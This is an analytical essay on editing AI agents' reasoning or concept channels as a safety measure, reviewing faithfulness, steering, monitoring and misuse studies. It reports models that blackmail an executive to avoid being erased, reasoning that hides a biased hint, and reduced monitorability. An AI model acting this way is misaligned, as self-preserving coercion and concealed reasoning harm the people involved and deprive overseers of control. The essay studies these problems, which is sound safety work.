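*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested edits to the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. When prompted to think step by step, the model wrote an average of four sentences.

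One test cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and compared the model's answer at that point with the one it gave after its full reasoning. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. For example, one question says that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, which makes the right answer 7.2%. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

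The last two columns below give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the team made the edit.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

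Edits changed the model's answers most on the algebra problems, which it did badly without written reasoning, and hardly at all on the science questions, which it could already answer. On the logic puzzles, the model followed its written reasoning even though the reasoning barely helped. On seven of the eight problem sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. Editing a capable model's reasoning on an easy task will therefore probably have little effect.

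Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information that helped the model answer. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed almost the same, so it seems to have depended on the plain meaning.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that mistakes planted in the model's written reasoning changed the answer most often when the model split a question into parts and answered each separately. Answering the parts separately probably makes it harder for the model to bypass its written reasoning, because it has fewer chances to work out the whole answer from the original question.

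All of these edits concern answers to exam questions. The developers had trained the 175-billion-parameter model to be a helpful assistant, not to reason at length, and four sentences gave it little opportunity to notice a planted mistake.

### Guidance at the start of the reasoning

Thinking Intervention, a method from a 2025 paper, adds text to the reasoning of models trained to reason. A program checks the model's latest tokens for a chosen trigger, such as the start of the reasoning or the word "wait". When the trigger appears, the program appends a sentence, and the model continues from there. For example, if the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the program adds "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

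On about 500 prompts with rules that a program can check, this raised the share of fully compliant answers by 3 to 7 percentage points across four models. In a harder test, the material the model had to work on contained an unrelated instruction that it was meant to ignore. The table shows the share of these instructions each model ignored when given a reminder in the prompt, guidance in its reasoning, or both.

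| Model | Neither | Reminder in prompt | Guidance in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

In the table, guidance in the reasoning beat a reminder in the prompt for two models, tied for one and lost for one. This supports a weaker claim than the paper makes when it presents its method as clearly better than prompting. Using both was best for every model, so the edit adds something that the prompt alone does not.

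In these two tests, the guidance repeats what the model's operator already wants, much as the oracle's thoughts in Thought Cloning agreed with the mission. The team's safety test involves a conflict, because the user asks for something harmful and the guidance is meant to make the model refuse. Without guidance, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of such requests. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points, but the models still answered many harmful requests. The two larger models also continued to answer nearly all harmless questions. Longer safety instructions made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless questions.

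The same kind of guidance worked less well when it was placed in the middle or near the end of the reasoning. The team suspects that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. Attention maps, which show the parts of the text that the model draws on as it writes, showed that it drew mostly on its own reasoning and little on the prompt. This may explain why guidance in the reasoning can add to the effect of a reminder, but attention alone doesn't show what determined the answer.

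### Hand-written sentences against the model's own

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a fictional scenario in which an AI model handles a company's email. The model learns that an executive will erase it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail, inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, and let the model continue.

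The researchers wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. They got the rest by having the model continue its own reasoning many times from the chosen point and picking a continuation that happened to express the intended meaning. The paper calls these resampled sentences *on-policy*, because the model could plausibly have written them there, and the other sentences *off-policy*.

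Off-policy sentences left the rate of blackmail almost unchanged. Resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely.

A language model's next word depends only on the text so far, whoever typed it. If a person typed exactly the sentence that the model would have sampled, the result would be the same. So the difference must lie in the sentences themselves. Suppose the reasoning is heading towards a threatening email and someone inserts "But is that ethical?" The edit can fail in several steps:

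1. The prompt and the earlier reasoning, which made the threat likely, are still there, and one sentence has to outweigh them.
2. The new sentence may fit badly with the one before it. The model has had little practice in continuing from such text, so its response is hard to predict.
3. Training for correct answers probably teaches a model to recover from its own slips. A remark that doesn't fit resembles a slip, so the model may ignore or overrule it.
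4. Every later sentence gives the model another chance to return to the old plan.

Keeping the model from returning to a plan it has dropped matters most in long reasoning. Suppose an edit makes the model drop its plan 65% of the time, but each later sentence has a 5% chance of bringing the plan back. After 40 sentences, the plan would have stayed absent in about 8% of cases (0.65 × 0.95⁴⁰).

Macar and colleagues' own figures suggest that something like this happened. They compared the text just before and just after each insertion, about 128 characters on either side, and also repeated the test on mathematics problems. (In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.)

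| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly affected the outcome. The model must often have returned to blackmail later or reached it another way. In one case, the question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" changed the plan, but the new plan was to expose the executive's behaviour so that the company would remove him.

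In mathematics, hand-written sentences changed the immediate plan more often than resampled ones did. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

The hand-written and resampled sentences differ in how specific they are, as well as in how natural they are. The hand-written "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere, whereas the resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea before it. A person who wrote an equally specific objection might do better than the experiment suggests. But Macar and colleagues also had a program build probable sentences using the model's own word probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones.

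Someone correcting a model by resampling can only select text the model might already write. If none of the continuations raises an ethical objection, they cannot select one that does. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, and Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to studying a model afterwards than to supervising it as it runs.

### When deleted content comes back

If someone deletes a plan from the reasoning, the model may write it again soon afterwards. Macar and colleagues measure this with a *resilience* score. They delete a sentence and let the model continue from that point. A program then searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they delete that sentence too and repeat the process. The score is the number of rounds before the content stops reappearing.

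They then measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ by using only the continuations in which nothing like it ever returns:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( outcomes when nothing like Sᵢ returns ‖ outcomes with Sᵢ present )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of outcomes are identical. If two outcomes start out equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 means that the probability of each shifts by about three percentage points.

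Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and mattered more. Deleting the most alarming sentence about survival would therefore probably not have prevented the blackmail.

The result for plans follows partly from how the measure is defined. If no sentence resembling "threaten to expose the affair" appears anywhere in the reasoning, the model is unlikely to send that threat, whatever the reason for the plan's absence. The measure selects continuations by what appears later in them, so it doesn't show that deleting the plan once would change the outcome. The low score for self-preservation remarks is more informative, because a model could easily leave them out and still blackmail the executive.

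Some influences are spread across many sentences of a model's reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so deleting one sentence would leave most of its influence in place.

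### Edits that change what an agent does

Two studies from October 2026 measure agents' actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents managing a few files. The agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. It is sometimes told that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

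Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it reasoned before each command, and in 22.8% when it did not. To test whether the commands followed from the written reasoning, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had the model reason about both, then gave it one history with the reasoning it had written for the other. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the locked file.

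| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
| The agent's own | 0 | 0 |
| Written for the history with the file unlocked | 43 | 41 |

With the same reasoning, the agents moved the file in 45 and 41 pairs when it really was unlocked. When the researchers held the reasoning constant, changing the history made almost no difference to the action, even though the full history was in the prompt and the agents could have acted on it directly.

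When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the decision about moving the file changed in only one pair. Mouseli and Moayedi infer that the agent acts on the conclusions in the text. By the time someone corrects "the file is unlocked", the text already contains the model's conclusion and plan.

On the real tag robots, correcting five values in the list of concepts was enough because the action selector then worked out the move from those values. A person editing written reasoning, however, also has to change the conclusion, or delete everything after the corrected fact and let the model write the rest again. Supplying the facts alone did not solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with an accurate table of every lock, 32% of its attempts still broke the rule, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning on the same prompts.

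In a version where the lock had changed once, swapping the reasoning redirected Qwen3-8B again but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Across 303 pairs, reasoning written for the locked file led to 7 moves with either history, and reasoning written for the unlocked file led to 12 with either. The two sets of reasoning hardly differed in what they recommended, so a swap could change little, and its small effect doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B ignored the text.

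An edit to the reasoning also lasts for only one command, because these models' software by default removes earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. Notes in the agent's visible replies stay, but they can go out of date. In 75 cases, a later event locked a file that a note had correctly listed as unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times with its notes in the prompt and 10 times without them. A correction meant to last should therefore state something that later events won't make false.

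In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an agent that reasons before each move, in a gridworld much like DoorKey. They stopped its reasoning partway, added one sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct, and made it choose at once. The table shows how often it switched to that move, depending on how probable its eventual move had been just before the edit.

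| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The suggestion had a much stronger effect than the off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario, probably in large part because the agent had no chance to reconsider and the sentence named a specific move instead of expressing a general doubt. The figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect one sentence would have if the agent could keep reasoning.

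The experiment also gives a reason to edit early. The agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, usually hundreds of tokens before a decision appeared in the text. A supervisor who waited for the written decision would be editing when the agent's choice is hardest to change.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by altering the network's activations instead of its words, but none of the activation edits they tried controlled the move nearly as well as editing the words. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with the desired move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the targeted activations, across the last 12 tokens, with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases.

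Neither study tested whether editing an agent's reasoning can correct its mistakes. The researchers steered agents towards a different, often worse, action to see whether the text affected the agent's choice. Okcu and colleagues could easily test correction, because they know the best moves and the agent's preferred move was not among them at 23% of the points they checked. They could insert one of the best moves at those points, let the agent finish its reasoning, and count how many more games it wins.

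People can also edit an agent's plan before it starts. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave software-repair agents a standard plan with phases for finding the relevant code, reproducing the fault, patching it and checking the patch. It then tested the effect of removing or adding a phase. With a phase removed, the agents followed the remaining ones almost perfectly and in order, but a bad, incomplete plan led to worse results than no plan. Agents with no plan still went through some of the standard phases, so deleting a phase from the plan doesn't guarantee that an agent will skip it.

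### Whether the text still reflects behaviour

The models in these editing experiments are small by 2026 standards, and most providers of closed models don't let users edit the reasoning. For the largest models, the public evidence is mainly about monitoring, meaning how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* (2026) quotes the model card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model can be monitored compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

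Edits to Astra's reasoning might work despite these findings, because text that is a poor guide to behaviour could still influence it. But the findings make it harder for a person to know which sentence to change. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers also worry that other companies will extend a design used in Astra until models reason entirely outside readable text. A supervisor would then have no written reasoning to edit.

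## Is the power to edit the main safety benefit?

Editing is only one of several reasons designers give for making an agent's decisions pass through readable text or concepts. Hu and Clune say a person can use an agent's readable thoughts to diagnose why it goes wrong, steer it by correcting its thinking, and stop it before it carries out an unsafe plan. They don't rank these benefits, and they warn against treating their method, Thought Cloning, as a complete safety solution.

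Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, put more weight on correction. They argue that people need words and named concepts to advise an AI system as well as to understand it, because otherwise the two must exchange raw data such as images and recordings of behaviour. Suppose a passenger wants a self-driving car to avoid a street when the school there lets out. The passenger can say so in one sentence. Choosing between pairs of recorded drives would take far longer, and the car might still conclude that the passenger dislikes the street at all hours.

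However, the agent they have in mind makes decisions using its own internal representations rather than these shared symbols, and a separate interface translates between those representations and the person's vocabulary. Overwriting a symbol in the interface would not change the agent's action, so advice has to change its model or preferences, for example by adding a constraint. Their argument therefore supports a shared vocabulary for corrections, but not specifically a channel that people can overwrite. They also expect the translation to be noisy and the vocabulary incomplete. If a person's demonstration depends on a concept that the vocabulary lacks, the agent may explain the demonstration with the concepts it has and learn the wrong lesson.

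### Goals stored as sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that *language agents* make a catastrophic loss of control much less likely. These agents call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files. A person can therefore state the goal in English instead of designing a reward, read the agent's plans, and disable the agent if it plans to seek power.

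Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the size of the effect by starting from an earlier estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems in use will seek power, that people will fail to stop them, and that the result will be a catastrophe.

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

They divide the first and third numbers by ten and the second by two, which lowers the risk to 0.05%. Smaller reductions give 1.9%. They cut the first two numbers on the grounds that goals and rules are easy to state in English, and the third on the grounds that a dangerous agent is easy to detect and disable. The cuts for stated goals alone would leave a risk of about 0.5%, and the cut for detection alone would leave about 1%. None of these figures is a measurement, but the argument evidently relies at least as much on writing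 goals as on reading plans and halting agents. Writing a goal is close to editing, since a person could later replace the sentence in the file.

The argument works only if the agent acts on that sentence as a person would read it. Some readers objected that a program can give stored English any role. For instance, it could save every task as its opposite and reverse it before use. The philosophers answered that anyone who knows an agent's architecture can work out what its stored sentences do. That is a good answer for ordinary program code, but the language model's response to a word comes from training. In MiniRTS, nobody could have learned from the architecture alone that "swordman" had shifted towards "spearman".

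The language model might also pursue goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, and any plan it saved for later would be in readable memory. Critics replied that a model trained to act as an agent would learn what its outputs do. It also wouldn't need a saved plan if it could work out the same plan again from each similar prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini responded that this describes a different kind of system, and that they claim only that some ways of building language agents are safer. This is fair, but it greatly narrows the claim, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models that operate tools.

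They were also not persuaded by evidence that written reasoning can hide the influence of a biased prompt, partly because GPT-4 did not repeat the error when they tried it. In a later experiment by Macar and colleagues, a model followed misleading hints without mentioning them, which suggests that the problem is not limited to older models.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have since given several reasons to doubt that people will manage to align powerful AI with human values. One is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. This is compatible with the earlier argument, because agents with written goals could be safer than the alternatives and still not be safe enough.

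### What people can do without editing

The claim that editing is the main safety benefit is more distinctive and easier to test if it covers only edits made while the agent runs, not pruning or concept-based rewards. The table compares these edits with the alternatives.

| Use of the channel | Best evidence in agents | What it requires | If run-time edits were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time editing | True concepts raised the real tag robots' wins from 25% to 95% | A known right value, and actions that follow the channel | Lost |
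| Reading to find faults | The training fault in Thought Cloning and the shortcut in Pong | Contents that reflect how the agent decides | Kept, but harder to check |
| Halting | Thought Cloning agents broke almost no rules | A plan that appears in the channel before the act | Kept |
| Guided training | Pong agents learned to play without the opponent's position | Time to retrain, and concept values during training | Kept |

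Hu and Clune found a fault by reading the agent's thoughts, and Delfosse and colleagues found one by reading the decision tree. Both teams made a lasting repair by changing the training, so neither needed a run-time edit.

But a person who reads the channel can misjudge which parts of it matter. The most direct check is to change the contents and see whether the action changes, as Grupen did with his cooking agents and Mouseli and Moayedi did with swapped reasoning. Without edits, researchers would have to alter the environment, as the Pong team did when it hid the opponent. This is often harder. For example, it is hard to arrange a kitchen in which only the teammate's orientation is different. So far, editing may have been more useful for testing what a channel's contents do than for correcting agents.

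The halting test is more direct evidence about safety than most of the editing experiments because it counted forbidden acts rather than wins or completed missions. But halting fails when stopping is itself dangerous. If the delivery van is halfway over a railway crossing and its plan is to turn into a closed road, the supervisor needs to give it another plan, because switching it off would leave it on the tracks and there is no time to retrain it. Such cases are the best argument for run-time editing, and the real-robot result makes it plausible that an edit can rescue an agent that is failing badly.

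Present evidence, though, better supports readability than run-time editing as the main safety benefit. Halting an agent depends on being able to read its channel, and so do most decisions about what to edit or retrain. An experiment could test this ranking by letting some people edit an agent's plan during a task and others only stop it, then comparing how often the agents broke rules and how many tasks they finished in each group.

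### How quickly a person can correct an agent

The human instructors in MiniRTS gave an instruction about once every 68 seconds. A person can keep up this pace because each instruction covers many actions. In the game of tag, the oracle checked every concept at every step. If a person did the oracle's job for a robot that made ten decisions a second, they would have to check at least 3,400 concept values across 680 decisions in the same 68 seconds.

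Some concepts change slowly enough for a person to correct. The attackers in tag follow one script, so a supervisor who recognised it could set the strategy concept once and leave it. But the robots improved most when given the true angles and distances, which change constantly.

A program can keep up with the agent, but a program that always knows the true values could replace the encoder. If the values are available only during testing, engineers can use them to retrain the encoder. The real-robot result therefore shows how much a better encoder would help, but it poorly predicts what a human supervisor could achieve.

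People can work more slowly if each correction lasts longer, as an instruction or a change made through training does.

### People who repaired a game bot

Most experiments on editing agents used a program in place of a person. In Xu and colleagues' study, 30 students commanded MiniRTS executors, but their task was to win games, not to find and repair a fault. The much larger study by Bogani and colleagues used classifiers rather than agents.

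In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) asked 13 people to repair a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. None was an expert in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science and all had played the game. The bot chooses its actions from named variables, such as the distance to the nearest enemy and whether a cliff is nearby. The team built a level in which the bot failed at three points. It ran into enemies when coins were overhead, died when a platform blocked its jump, and jumped in circles forever near a trapped enemy.

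A participant pauses the game, goes back to the frame where the trouble starts, and asks why the bot acted as it did or why it didn't do something else. The program fills in a sentence with the variables that seem most relevant, how safe the action is, and the bot's current goal. The participant can then change this sentence through menus, for example by changing the action from "run right" to "jump right" and the goal from "make progress" to "kill an enemy".

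The bot doesn't read this sentence when it chooses an action. The program computes the sentence afterwards, for instance by simulating two seconds of play and naming the part of the reward that grew most. The edit works because it starts a short round of training:

1. The program builds a small practice environment that matches the variables in the edited sentence.
2. The bot begins each attempt with the suggested action. After a few steps it follows its old policy, except that it acts at random with a probability of 0.2, which rises by 0.05 after every failure.
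3. The user's goal is the only source of reward, and practice normally ends once the bot has reached it three times.
4. The program computes a new policy from this experience and applies it in every state that matches the description.

This takes between 5 and 30 seconds. Twelve of the 13 participants repaired the bot well enough for it to finish the level, and they spent about 25 minutes on average on the three faults. The other participant could not stop the bot from jumping in circles. Only eight participants made all the changes they wanted, because the bot's variables and its two-second view of the future could not express some of them.

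The results are encouraging because ordinary players made lasting repairs in minutes. But Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had no comparison group, so the explanations may have added little to the benefit of letting players suggest an action and a goal at the right frame. The participants also knew the game well enough to know what the bot should have done, while someone supervising a less familiar system might not. The researchers report no tests of the repaired bots on other levels, where a patch for "similar" states could do harm. They also warn that patches with conflicting goals can produce unwanted behaviour.

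### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken aims

The hardest objection to editing is that it repairs mistaken beliefs more readily than mistaken aims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents that researchers trained to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agents went on collecting keys for their own sake. If such an agent had a concept channel, the channel might correctly show nine keys and one chest, and the agent would still go after the tenth key. As with the van that speeds up for pedestrians, the fault is in how the agent acts on the channel's contents.

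The philosophers' answer is to put the agent's goal in the channel. They predict that a language agent with the written goal of opening chests would collect only the keys it needs, because language models understand what keys are for. A person could then correct a bad goal by rewriting a sentence. This is plausible, but older plans may survive the change, as old conclusions did in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, so a person who replaces a goal should probably also delete the plans that came from it. The agent may also have aims other than the written goal, since training for reward can instil them.

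The best reply for agents without written goals is that pruning and concept-based rewards can change their aims through retraining. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi offer some evidence that one method can repair both a wrong model of how a game works and a badly chosen reward. To find out what had caused the three faults, they trained eight new bots with adjusted rewards, which took between three and seven hours per bot. Two still had all three faults, and the other six had only one, running into enemies beneath coins. The team therefore believes that this fault came from a wrong model of the game and the other two from the reward. Their participants repaired both kinds. The diagnosis is tentative, because a different reward might have removed the last fault as well.

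The key-hoarding agent shows what this reply requires of a designer. Pruning "key" from the concepts would stop the hoarding, but it could also leave the agent unable to find the keys it needs. Penalizing each surplus key seems better, but the designer would also have to add levels with more keys than chests. Keys are scarce in the original training levels, so an agent retrained there would never have a surplus, is never penalized, and would not change. The Mario method largely avoids this problem because it builds the practice environment around the situation in which the user saw the fault.

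Retraining can correct aims, which answers the objection to these designs as a whole but not the objection to the narrower claim about run-time editing. The channel helps with retraining mainly by supplying vocabulary. For example, a designer can penalise "surplus keys" more easily if the system already counts keys and chests.

### Who else can use the edit

Anyone who can correct an agent through its channel can also misdirect it. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, makes this argument about language agents in general. If they are easier to align with people's intentions, they are also easier to align with harmful ones, so more people will build harmful systems. Yum sees dangers from careless and misinformed users as well as from criminals and hostile states, and concludes that language agents will probably do more harm than good.

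Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a difficult trade-off but rejects this conclusion. One has to compare the risk with a baseline in which nobody adopts the strategy, and many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would still be possible then. Yum's list also leaves out a catastrophe caused by an AI system that nobody controls, which is the risk that language agents are supposed to reduce.

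The MiniRTS results allow a small comparison of this kind. The obedient executor won 57.8% of its games without commands, 92.6% with the oracle and 0.9% with the saboteur. If the saboteur gave the orders in a share s of games and the oracle in the rest, the executor would win

92.6 − 91.7 · s

percent of them. This is better than playing without commands as long as s is below 38%. If each percentage point lost to sabotage counted ten times as much as a point gained from good orders, the limit would fall to about 6%. How much misuse a design can tolerate therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst edits are.

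Run-time edits are also hard to trace because they leave the weights unchanged. Unless the system kept a log of edits, an investigator who examined the network afterwards would find nothing wrong. Someone who can only halt an agent can disrupt its work, perhaps seriously, but cannot give it a new goal. A designer could therefore let many people read the channel and stop the agent, but allow only a few to edit the channel.
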